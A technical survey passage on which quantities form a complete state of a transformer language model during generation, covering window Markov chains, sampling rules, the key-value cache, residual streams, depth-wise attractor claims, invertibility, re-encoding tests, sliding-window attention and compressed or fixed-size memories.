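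Top-p sampling can completely change the stationary distribution, as the toy language of the previous section shows. In that language the chance of a 1 is 0.1 after 00, 0.9 after 01 and 0.5 after 10 or 11. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 removes the 1 after 00, because the 0 alone has a probability of 0.9. After 10 and 11, it keeps both tokens. A run that reaches 00 now produces only zeros, and a run that starts from 11 gets there after seven tokens on average. There is still only one stationary distribution, but the share of 1s in a long text falls from 31.8 per cent to zero.

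If we also raise the chance of a 1 after 11 to 0.9, uniqueness fails too. A run that reaches 11 then produces only ones, just as a run that reaches 00 produces only zeros. The distribution concentrated on 11 is stationary, as are the one concentrated on 00 and every mixture of the two, so the prompt can affect the text however long the run continues. With full sampling, the same language would have a single stationary distribution. For a real model under top-k or top-p sampling, the general theorems guarantee only that at least one exists.

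Zero probabilities can arise even without such a rule. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, a token whose logit is 11 below the highest can therefore never be sampled, although its exact probability is positive.

Most runs also end with a special end-of-text token, after which the program stops. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) treats this token as an *absorbing state*, which the chain can enter but never leave. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that full sampling always reaches it eventually if the model's activations stay within fixed limits, as they do in networks that rescale them at each layer. The token then has at least some fixed probability $\xi > 0$ at every step, so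 the chance that the run is still going after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero.

If the chain includes stopping, its stationary distribution is still unique, but it puts all its probability on the finished state and so contains no information about the text. Zekri and colleagues avoid this only because their chain treats the end-of-text token like any other and continues generating tokens after it.

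The sampling rule can also prevent a run from stopping. Welleck and colleagues constructed a model that always stops under full sampling but never stops under greedy decoding, because the end-of-text token ranks last at every step. Top-k and top-p sampling can fail in the same way. In experiments with networks trained on Wikipedia text, some outputs ran far past the length of the longest training sequence. Welleck and colleagues fix top-k and top-p sampling by keeping the end-of-text token among the candidates at every step. Since the same weights can give a chain that stops, one that cycles, or one that runs forever without settling into a cycle, any statement about a model's long-run behaviour has to specify the sampling rule.

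In ordinary use, few runs are long enough for the long-run theorems to matter. *State of AI* (2026) covers requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In its data, the average request in late 2025 had just over 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 of output. Since the average total was about 6,400 tokens, at most about one request in twenty can have reached 128,000 tokens, and many newer models have windows larger than that. Most runs therefore stop while the chain is still in its transient states, and the stationary distribution assigns probability zero to every window they pass through.

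### No distance and no second look

Apart from the assumption about bounded activations, these theorems don't depend on the details of the network. They hold for any rule that turns up to K tokens into probabilities, including a transformer with random weights. (Zekri and colleagues exclude older recurrent networks, whose memory has no fixed window.) This generality makes the window chain reliable for determining whether a long-run distribution or a cycle exists, and under what conditions. But because the theorems apply to both trained and untrained networks, they can't explain what is distinctive about a trained network's text.

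The window chain also lacks a notion of distance, which the definition of an attractor needs. In the transition matrix, two windows that differ by a comma are separate rows, just like two windows with unrelated text. Counting the positions at which two windows have different tokens gives odd results, because when a full window loses its oldest token, all the others move up one place. A window of ordinary prose therefore differs from its successor at almost every position, although the two share nearly all their text.

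Full windows also almost never recur. Zekri and colleagues put GPT-3's training text at $5\times10^{11}$ tokens. Even if a new window started at every token, the text would contain at most that many of the $10^{9628}$ possible windows. An experimenter can save a window and run the model from it many times to see how that text might continue. But unless the model is in a loop, a long run will practically never return to the same full window by itself, so researchers can't estimate the stationary distribution by counting visits. To count visits, they have to treat many different windows as the same state, and the chain provides no rule for grouping them.

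## Which internal activations make up a complete state?

Activations are vectors, so they have a measure of distance, which the window chain lacks. This makes them useful for finding attractors. But a forward pass produces many activations. For a full window, GPT-2-small computes 1,024 residual-stream vectors at each of its twelve layers, as well as queries, keys and values. Most studies record only a small subset of these, and not every subset is a state.

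### Why the key-value cache is a state

Pakniyat proves that the key-value cache is a state as long as the window has room for another token. The first step is to prove that a new token changes nothing at the earlier positions, which was assumed in the description of the cache.

Adding a token to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions in any layer. Suppose the text has n tokens and a new one arrives at position n + 1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the position number, so the first n vectors are the same as before. Now assume that the first n vectors entering some layer are also the same as before. The model computes the query, key and value at each position from that position's vector alone, so these stay the same too. When attention updates position i, the program sets the score of every later position to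 minus infinity, which gives it a weight of exp(−∞) = 0, so the new token contributes nothing to the earlier positions. The small neural network in the second half of the layer (often called the *MLP*) processes each position separately, so it can't carry information backwards either. The first n vectors leaving the layer are therefore the same as before, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

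It remains to show that the program can process the new token with the cache alone. Write $X_n$ for the keys and values of the first n positions at all layers. The new token's vector starts from w and its position number, which is one more than the length of the cache. At each layer, attention combines this vector's query, key and value with the stored keys and values, and never needs the old tokens or their residual vectors. At the end the program has the logits z for the next prediction and one new key and value for each attention head in each layer, which it adds to the cache:

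$$X_{n+1}=\varphi(X_n,w),\qquad z=\eta(X_n,w).$$

The functions φ and η depend only on the model's weights, so if two texts lead to the same cache and are followed by the same tokens, their later caches and logits will also be the same. The logits also depend on the newest token, w, so the full state just before a forward pass is the cache of the earlier tokens together with w.

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) had already described the cache in similar terms. It treats a transformer as a recurrent network whose memory is a table that gains a row with each token, rather than a vector of fixed size. This growth makes the cache less useful for finding attractors. Caches for 100 and 101 tokens have different numbers of entries, so they can't be equal, and there is no obvious distance between them.

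### Sufficient but not minimal

Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. A statistic is *sufficient* if the rest of the data would add nothing to the prediction, and the proof shows that the cache is sufficient. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if one can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains only distinctions that matter for predicting the future.

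The cache fails this second requirement. If a transformer has perfectly learned the toy language used in the discussion of single tokens, its predictions depend only on the last two tokens. After a thousand tokens, those two are sufficient, but they don't determine the other 998 rows of the cache.

The text is as complete a state as the cache, because the program can rebuild the cache by running the text through the model again, but the cache is much larger. At each of its twelve layers, GPT-2-small stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each for every token, which adds up to 18,432 numbers per token. In the text, the same token is a single number, its index in the vocabulary. At two bytes per number, a full window takes up 2 kilobytes as text and about 38 megabytes as a cache.

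The cache saves time. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters write 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with a cache and once by re-running the whole text at every step. Each model wrote the same 30 tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

Much of the cache also makes little difference on average. Oren and colleagues limited its size by repeatedly discarding the token that received the least attention. Three models of about 7 billion parameters predicted the text of books almost as well with an eighth of the usual 4,096 rows as with all of them. Answering questions about research papers required half the rows. Qasim and colleagues applied a stricter test to five such methods, including this one. Even with three-quarters of the rows, the models reproduced only 6 to 28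 per cent of the tokens that they wrote with the full cache. This low match doesn't show that the new text was worse, because one early difference is enough to make the two texts diverge, but it does show that a cache good enough for predicting books can still be far from an exact state.

### Storing one vector per position

Each key and value is a fixed function of the residual vector that enters the layer at the same position. Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is redundant and that the residual stream is the real state. They prove that the residual vectors of all positions at any one layer determine the next-token probabilities, because the later layers have no other input.

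They also tested this by *patching*, or replacing activations from one run with those from another. They gave SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers, the question "What language is spoken in France?" Then they replaced its residual vectors at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" and let the forward pass continue. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose, and its probabilities exactly matched those of the Australian run. The same happened at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Since the patch replaces everything the later layers use, this result follows from the network's design, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as described.

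This test covers only one prediction, but a state must also determine later ones. Suppose the patch is at layer 15, and the program keeps its cache and generates another token. The layers below 15 now use the stored keys and values from the French question, while layers 15 and above use those from the Australian one. The continuation can therefore differ from the Australian run, even though the vectors at layer 15 were identical. Continuing correctly from those vectors alone would require first working out which text produced them. A middle layer's vectors alone therefore determine the rest of one forward pass but not the rest of the text.

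This gap affects the memory savings that Qasim and colleagues report. In Gemma 3-4B, which has 34 layers, the keys and values take 136 KB per token. A residual vector of 2,560 numbers takes 5 KB, and Qasim and colleagues write that one such vector serves all the layers. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but the program must then run the old token through the whole network again. That vector also contains no more information than the token's ID, which fits in 4 bytes. Their fast method, which computes each key and value with a single multiplication, needs the residual vector at every layer. Storing those vectors takes 170 KB per token, which is more than the keys and values take.

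| Candidate, for Gemma 3-4B | Size | Determines the next prediction | Determines later predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | at most 4 bytes per token | yes | yes |
| Vectors of all positions entering the first layer | 5 KB per token | yes | yes |
| Vectors of all positions at one middle layer | 5 KB per token | yes | not by themselves |
| Cache of the earlier tokens, with the newest token | 136 KB per token | yes | yes |
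| Last-token activation at the final layer | 5 KB in total | yes | no |

Tests on Gemma also showed that vectors without position numbers do not make up a complete state. In 29 of Gemma's layers, attention covers only a limited number of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values with a procedure that ignored how these layers handle position, Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a four-choice test, fell from 49.2 per cent to 25.0, the level of guessing. The text itself was complete, since the same model had passed the 30-token test.

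### Why the last-token activation is not enough

The *last-token activation* is the residual vector of the newest token at one chosen layer. It is easy to record and stays the same size however long the text is, so its path is easy to plot. At the final layer, it determines the next-token probabilities. But to predict the token after that, the model also needs the keys and values of the earlier positions.

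A hand-built one-layer transformer shows that the last-token activation can be an incomplete state. Suppose the model continues any text by repeating its last three tokens, using attention at each position to copy the token from two places back. After either "red green blue" or "red black blue", attention copies "red" and the model predicts "red". If attention is sharp enough for all the other attention weights to round to zero, the last-token activation is identical in the two cases, because it combines "blue", the third position and a copy of "red". The caches, however, differ in their entries for the second word. One step later, attention copies that word, and the model outputs "green" in one text and "black" in the other.

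Such exact coincidences may be rare in a trained model. Two texts usually produce slightly different vectors, so a vector could in principle identify its text, but only up to a certain length. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual precision of 16 bits each. Choosing one token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. For texts of more than about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible texts than possible vectors, and the context window holds about 128,000 tokens. Even for shorter texts, the network does not recover the text from the vector, but uses the cache to compute the next step.

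Because old positions never change, the vector at each position is the last-token activation from when that token was the newest. A record of all these activations, at every layer, would therefore be enough to rebuild the cache. The last-token activation is only the newest entry in that record, as the latest token is only the newest entry in the window. A plot of it leaves out part of the state, just as a plot of a thrown ball's position leaves out its velocity. Under greedy decoding, a system whose complete state returns exactly to an earlier point must repeat itself from there. This doesn't follow when the path of the last-token activation crosses itself, because the caches at the two moments may differ and lead to different futures. Jaca and colleagues' trajectories over generation steps are incomplete in this way.

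### Depth as a second clock

Many studies of activations follow them from layer to layer within one forward pass. If $H^{(\ell)}$ stands for the residual vectors of all positions after layer ℓ, the rule is

$$H^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(H^{(\ell-1)}\big),\qquad \ell=1,\ldots,L.$$

When each layer is treated as a time step, $H^{(\ell)}$ together with the layer number is a complete state, as Qasim and colleagues' proof implies. The last-token activation is again incomplete, because attention brings in information from other positions at every layer.

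Unlike on the generation clock, F has an index here because each layer has its own weights, and the updates stop after layer L. This is a problem for attractors, because a trajectory must approach an attractor and then stay in it. A layer may move a point that the previous layer left unchanged, and there are no updates after layer L during which a trajectory could stay in an attractor.

One can still ask whether the layers bring nearby states closer together, but trajectories can converge on one another without there being an attractor. Suppose each layer acts on a single number by $x\mapsto x/2+c_\ell$, with a different constant $c_\ell$ at each layer. Two starting values that are 1 apart are less than 0.001 apart after ten layers, whatever the constants are. But the numbers need not approach a fixed value, because each new constant can shift them both.

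A model's vectors can settle across layers without the text settling. For every new token, the model starts again at the first layer with a new vector, and the previous pass affects the new one only through the chosen token and the entries left in the cache. Conversely, a model that writes "ha" forever is in a loop from token to token, even though its vectors still change between the first layer and the last within each pass.

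### Clustering in idealised attention

Mathematicians can prove that attractors exist in depth if they first replace the transformer with a simpler system. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token's vector as a particle on a sphere. They replace the separate layers with continuous time and let the particles move according to

$$\dot x_i=\mathbf P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j)}{\sum_m\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot x_m)}.$$

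The projection $\mathbf P_{x_i}$ removes any movement towards or away from the centre, so every vector keeps length 1. Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, with more weight on those similar to it. The number β determines how much similarity matters.

For vectors with at least three components, all the particles end up at a single point from almost any starting arrangement, whatever the value of β. Two particles are enough to see why, and why it can take so long. If the angle between them is θ, each turns towards the other at a speed of p sin θ, where p is the attention it pays to the other:

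$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\beta(1-\cos\theta)\big)}.$$

The angle therefore shrinks unless the particles start exactly opposite each other. At a right angle, p is 0.27 for β = 1 but only 0.00012 for β = 9, so the movement is about 2,000 times slower. With many particles, nearby ones merge quickly into groups, which then drift towards one another very slowly. The groups behave much like metastable sets, although their motion is deterministic.

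These theorems need strong assumptions. The model has one attention head, no MLP and infinitely many layers. Every token attends to every other, including later ones. The query, key and value matrices are the same in every layer, and in the main results they are identity matrices. An earlier paper by the same group, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), also kept the three matrices constant across layers. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) and *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) still omit the MLP, although Pakniyat points out that MLPs contain over two-thirds of a network's weights outside the vocabulary tables.

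Geshkovski and colleagues compared the theory with ALBERT XLarge v2, an older language model that uses the same weights at every layer. They fed it a paragraph from Wikipedia and measured how similar the vectors at different positions were. The vectors grew more alike through all 24 layers, and became even more alike when the researchers ran the model for 48 layers. ALBERT is a favourable case for the theory because every layer applies the same rule, so it can be run for extra layers. An ordinary language model uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token, so if all the vectors clustered at a single point, it would predict the same next word after "New" as after "the".

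The results also change when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in models that write text. The first token then attends only to itself. If the value matrix stretches one direction more than any other, the first token's vector turns towards that direction or its opposite. In 2024 Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured that all later tokens would also end up at one of these two directions if the value matrix stretches each of its main directions by a different positive factor. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved this with a counterexample of two tokens in a plane.

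In Yi's example, the value matrix multiplies the horizontal component by 8 and the vertical one by 3. The first token sits at the pole (1, 0). The second sits at (−0.8, 0.6) and gives a third of its attention to the first token and the rest to itself. The average that it moves towards is then

$$\tfrac13(8,0)+\tfrac23(-6.4,\,1.8)=(-1.6,\,1.2),$$

which is exactly twice its own vector. The second token therefore has no reason to turn, although it is at neither pole. Yi proves that this position is stable. In a simulation with 20,000 random starting points, 38 per cent of the runs ended at this or an equivalent position. Yi also constructed a stable arrangement of three tokens pointing in three directions at least 90 degrees apart.

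If the value matrix stretches two or more directions equally, and more than the rest, only arrangements with all tokens at one point can be stable. Yi proved that almost every starting arrangement converges to one point in some cases, for example when the tokens don't outnumber these directions. So even with constant weights and unlimited depth, the number and position of the clusters depend on the particular matrices. The theorems therefore don't prove that a trained model has attractors in depth.

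### Attractor claims in trained models

A trained model would be closer to the idealised systems if its layers all did roughly the same thing. Kayal and Dashti (2026) tested something like this in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*. For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted one linear map to all of a model's layer transitions at once, using one vector per layer for each prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the map explained about 99 per cent of the variance at each transition from the third layer to the thirty-third, but none at the first transition and 73 per cent at the last. Six other models showed a similar pattern.

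Much of this success comes from the residual stream being a running sum, which makes consecutive vectors similar. On five of the subjects, the linear map had an average error of 19.0 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for predicting no change. Kayal and Dashti also gave the map the true vector before every prediction, so errors could not build up. The study supports a shared linear approximation for single steps in the middle of the network, but it doesn't show that applying the map repeatedly would predict where the vectors end up.

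Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for attractors by disturbing the activations. They recorded the last-token activation of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each of 32 layers, before attention and before the MLP, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then projected these vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation and drew a grid of points in that plane. For the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they "teleported" the activations to each grid point and followed them through the next twelve recording points.

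After a jump at layer 7, 15 or 23, the trajectories tended to return towards the undisturbed path. After a jump at layer 0 they often ended far from it, and a jump at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the behaviour as attractor-like and suggest that the network may correct its own errors. They add that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and that future work should consider whole sequences of tokens.

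The last-token activation is only part of the state, so its return has another possible explanation. If the other positions keep their original vectors, attention copies information from them into the displaced vector at every later layer. The vector could then recover because the rest of the state was never disturbed. The failure at layer 31 is also hard to interpret, because layers are numbered from 0 and the last one leaves almost no time for a recovery. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the steps between layers grew along undisturbed trajectories, most steeply in the last third of the network. The steps would shrink if the trajectories were approaching a fixed point.

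Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, make the stronger proposal that the layers act as *contractions*, maps that bring all points closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor. They gave 28 prompts about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings* to Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 24, the vectors formed four separate groups, one for each fictional world, although the prompts had few words in common. As evidence for their proposal, they fitted a contraction for each concept. Applying it repeatedly moves the vectors from layer 0 to roughly their positions at layer 24.

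The groups are distinct enough to be useful. Chytas and Singh averaged the vectors of questions about certain invented authors and blocked any answer whose activations came too close to that average. In the easiest version of the test, the model then revealed almost nothing about those authors and did no worse on other questions. But this kind of filter only requires the groups to be separate at one layer.

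The fitted contractions are weak evidence for attractors. A contraction has a single fixed point, so four attractors require four different maps, and one has to know the concept before choosing the map, whereas the real network applies the same layers to every prompt. A contraction that takes a set of points to a tight group is also easy to find, since a map that sends everything close to the group's centre will do. The groups also appear at different depths, about layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages. The remaining layers process the vectors further, and Chytas and Singh don't show that the vectors stay where they are.

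In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) avoid most of these problems by defining their terms differently. They define the state as the set of vectors at all positions and say explicitly that the rule changes with every layer. They define a "basin" as a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, and they warn that this is not a basin of attraction in the usual sense.

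In Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers, Nishikawa and colleagues switched off attention at the context positions from a chosen layer onwards. The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed, which they read as a sign that the model had by then settled on a basin. Part of this effect is automatic, however, because a later start leaves fewer layers to switch off. Comparing attention with the MLPs is more informative, since both interventions cover the same number of layers. When they switched off the MLPs at all positions from an early layer, the token that had ranked first often fell by several orders of magnitude in the ranking. Switching off attention instead had a much smaller effect. This result comes from two prompts and one model, and it concerns which components matter for a single prediction, not how the text develops over many generation steps.

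## When do the text and the activations stop being interchangeable?

As long as the weights stay fixed and nobody edits the activations, the text and the key-value cache are both complete states, so they give the same forecast apart from rounding. They stop being interchangeable when a program discards or alters stored activations, or when something other than a written token passes from one forward pass to the next.

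### Do the activations determine the text?

The text determines the activations and, in theory, can also be recovered from them, even though attention averages many vectors into one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, the map from a prompt to its last-token activation at the final layer is *injective*, which means that different prompts always give different vectors.

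The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function h of the model's weights. This function is *analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights for which h is not zero, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last-token activation. The context window is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the probability that any pair shares an activation is also zero. Training by gradient descent doesn't change this, because a step almost never flattens a region of weights that has volume into one with no volume.

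The theorem requires smooth components, initial weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps of limited size. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer, but notes that the proof does not cover common practices such as clipping weight updates or training in low precision. The theorem also treats activations as real numbers of unlimited precision. Computers store them with limited precision, so some different long texts must produce the same activations, as the count of bits in Llama 3.1 8B showed.

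Collisions between texts that people actually write seem to be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of their models. von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed texts from activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vectors of all positions at one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and searches for the second, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2-small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average with gradients to decide which tokens to try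 first, and more than an hour when it tried them in random order.

With unlimited precision, the last-token activation would formally qualify as a state, because it would identify the whole text and therefore determine the future. But a program can't continue from that vector without first recovering the text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave doing this efficiently to future work. Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that nearby vectors have similar futures.

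### Does the output reveal the activations?

Most users see only the text a model writes. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether these users can work out from the text what is happening inside the model. Control engineers call a system *observable* if its outputs determine its starting state, and *reconstructible* if they determine its present state.

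A standard language model without hidden inputs is reconstructible. Every token it writes enters the context window, so an observer of its output knows the newest t tokens in the window after t steps, and all of them after a full window of output. An observer who also knows the prompt knows the whole window from the start, and can compute every activation from it using the weights.

This fails if the model receives an input that the observer can't see. Liu and colleagues placed a hidden item in front of the user's prompt in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, in four kinds of model:

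- a fixed token, like a very short system prompt
- a fixed vector that need not match any token
- a vector that the program recomputes at every step from the model's latest output
- a running average of such vectors

None of the four was observable. Up to 35 per cent of the hidden tokens that Liu and colleagues tried led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, and up to 20 per cent did so in LLaMA-2-7B, even after 100 tokens of output. Greedy decoding is partly responsible, because the observer sees only the top-ranked token and none of the probabilities. When they optimised the user's prompt to expose differences, the largest group of indistinguishable cases in GPT-2 shrank to about 1 per cent.

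Outputs that have been identical so far can still diverge later. Liu and colleagues searched for a hidden vector that would change LLaMA-2-7B's answer while leaving its beginning intact. Asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model defined the term in the same words with a harmless hidden token as with the optimised vector. It then listed typical uses with the token, but sent the reader to a website with the vector. The visible text was therefore not the state, since it was the same in both cases until the answers diverged. Adding the hidden item to the recorded text solves the problem if the item is a token, but if it is a vector that matches no token, the state has to include the vector itself.

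### The re-encoding test

*Re-encoding* means discarding the cache and running the text through the model again from scratch. It provides a direct test of whether a text is a state. The experimenter pauses a run and computes the next-token probabilities twice, once from the kept cache (p) and once after re-encoding the text (q). The difference between them is

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_{w}|p(w)-q(w)|,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If D is 0.02, the two versions never disagree by more than two percentage points about the probability that the next token belongs to a given set.

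The experimenter should add the same tokens to both versions and compare the probabilities again after each one, because LLaMA-2-7B's two answers agreed for a whole sentence before they diverged. A large D at any point shows that the text is not a state. Small values support treating the text as a state, but only for the runs and continuations tested.

Re-encoding only the last K tokens tests whether older text still has an influence, while re-encoding the whole text, including any hidden prompt, tests whether anything besides the text has affected the run. Both re-encodings must use the model's normal attention pattern and position numbers. Otherwise the test may fail for unrelated reasons, as when Gemma's score fell to chance in Qasim and colleagues' experiment.

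Rounding makes D slightly larger than zero even in the ordinary case. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format cannot represent 2049, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. A program that uses a cache adds numbers in a different order from one that re-encodes, so their logits can differ slightly. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on school maths problems both ways, with answers of up to 128 tokens. The two answers differed somewhere in every case, even under greedy decoding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model chose the same tokens both ways.

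Qasim and colleagues, by contrast, got identical text with and without a cache. They used different models and software, and they generated only 30 tokens, which left fewer opportunities for a near tie between two tokens. The two results are compatible and together suggest that 16-bit re-encoding is reliable for short stretches but not for reproducing a long run token by token.

Strictly speaking, the state of a particular run is its cache as stored, including rounding errors. A researcher who re-encodes the text may predict the wrong token at a near tie, and the two texts then diverge. As long as the texts agree, the probabilities are usually close, so the text remains a good approximation for questions about how often something happens. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish rounding from a real influence of missing text, because it removes almost all of the rounding differences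 without removing that influence.

### Traces of text from beyond the window

In *sliding-window attention*, each position attends only to the W most recent positions, counting itself. Information can still travel beyond this window because each layer can move it further. With W = 3, the first layer can bring information from token 1 to position 3, and the second can carry it to position 5. Each layer extends the reach by W − 1 positions, so L layers give a maximum reach of L(W − 1), as DeLise and Cromelin (2026) show in *Thinking Outside the Box*.

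The first version of Mistral 7B has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, so a prediction can depend on a token 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 places back. *Mistral 7B* (2023), which introduced the model, gives a rounded figure of 131,000. The program keeps cache entries only for the most recent 4,095 tokens, but those entries may contain information from much older tokens. Two runs with the same last 4,096 tokens therefore need not have the same future, even though attention can reach only those tokens directly. The state is the cache together with the newest token, rather than the last 4,096 tokens.

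A longer text would still work as the state, because the newest token and the 131,040 before it determine the prediction. At two bytes per token, that text takes up about a quarter of a megabyte. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) measured the cache at 512 megabytes in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*.

L(W − 1) is only an upper limit on the reach. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is proportional to W, however many layers there are. Each round of averaging dilutes distant information, and the residual stream preserves what was already at each position, so the influence of distant tokens shrinks exponentially.

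DeLise and Cromelin measured how much information survives, using a version of the re-encoding test. They limited the caches of five models to 512 positions and gave each model a secret code, followed by filler text that pushed the code out of the cache. The model then had to rank the code above three alternatives, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers re-encoded the last 512 tokens just after the code had dropped out, the models averaged 24 per cent. With the kept cache, some did far better:

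| Model | Correct with the code 2 tokens outside the window | Correct with the code 10 tokens outside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

(The tests at 10 tokens used a longer sentence to introduce the code.) Text that has left the window can also change the meaning of a token still in it. When the code was still in the window but the sentence introducing it had dropped out, the models were right 96 per cent of the time with the kept cache and 40 per cent after re-encoding. The code was the same token in both cases, but the kept cache held keys and values computed while the introduction was still in the window.

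Kannekanti and colleagues found a much sharper limit in Mistral 7B with its normal window. They hid a five-digit number in repetitive text and asked for it at the end. The model succeeded in all 72 trials where the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens away. With the window switched off and the weights unchanged, the model retrieved the number at every tested distance in prompts of about 8,000 tokens, so the window caused the failures.

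The two studies used different window sizes and different variants of the model, and writing out five digits takes more information than ranking one answer above three others. A trace of distant text could be too weak for the model to write out the digits and still change the probabilities. The last 4,096 tokens are therefore not an exact state, but they may be enough to predict whether Mistral 7B can quote a distant fact.

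Many newer models combine sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer, from Meta, has one full-attention layer after every three sliding-window layers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that uses the same ratio but also begins with full attention, so the vectors entering every sliding-window layer can contain information from the whole preceding text. The limit of L(W − 1) doesn't apply to such models, and their state is either the complete set of caches or the whole text.

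### Caches that lose, merge or rewrite entries

To save memory, some programs delete cache entries that seem unimportant. The state then consists of the remaining entries, the newest token and any records that the deletion rule uses. For example, if the rule deletes the entry for the token that has received the least total attention, the state includes the running totals. A researcher who re-encodes the whole text restores the deleted entries, and so would overestimate what the model can still recall.

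The same text can even produce two different caches. Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026) point out in *Key-Value Means* that many compression methods store every token of the prompt and start deleting or merging only when the model begins to write. If a user pastes in a paragraph that the model wrote in an earlier run, the cache may keep all of it, whereas the original run compressed part of it. To reproduce a run, one has to know both the text and where the prompt ended, and then repeat the same compression.

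*Key-Value Means* presents a model that merges entries. Recent tokens keep their exact keys and values. When a block of tokens becomes too old, the model adds most of their keys and values to the most similar rows of a compressed memory. This memory can have a fixed size, such as 256 rows, or grow more slowly than the text. The state consists of the compressed memory and the exact recent entries. Re-encoding the whole text reproduces this state, because merging is part of the model's normal computation, but re-encoding only the recent tokens does not. The model may not be able to quote every token in the text, because a sum doesn't preserve its separate terms. The version with 256 rows had trouble finding facts hidden in very long essays, but the version with a growing memory did well.

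In *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025), Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues add a small second transformer that rewrites the cache. Each time the model finishes a line of reasoning, the second transformer changes the entries for that line and for some earlier tokens that the line attended to strongly. The method improved results on mathematics tests by up to 6.6 percentage points. The proof that the cache is a state assumes that the entries for old tokens stay fixed when new ones arrive, which is no longer true here. The cache is still a state if the update rule includes the rewriting. But re-encoding the text with the original model alone would produce a cache without the revisions, and therefore the wrong probabilities.

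### Memories of fixed size

Some models replace part or all of the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, describe several such designs, including Mamba-2, a *state-space model*. In a simple version of *linear attention*, each layer stores a matrix S and updates it with every token:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t.$$

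The row vectors q, k and v are again the query, key and value, and o is the output. The product $k_t^{\top}v_t$ is a matrix that stores the value under its key. The factor $\alpha_t$, which is greater than zero and at most one, determines how much of the old memory remains.

The state of a purely recurrent model is the set of these matrices across all layers, together with the newest token. The text determines the matrices, but different texts can produce the same ones. For example, if α is 1 and two tokens have the same key, with values 2 and 5, the memory holds their sum, 7, just as it would for the values 3 and 4. A variant called the *delta rule* corrects the old entry instead of adding to it. At full strength, a new value of 5 replaces the old one, whatever that was.

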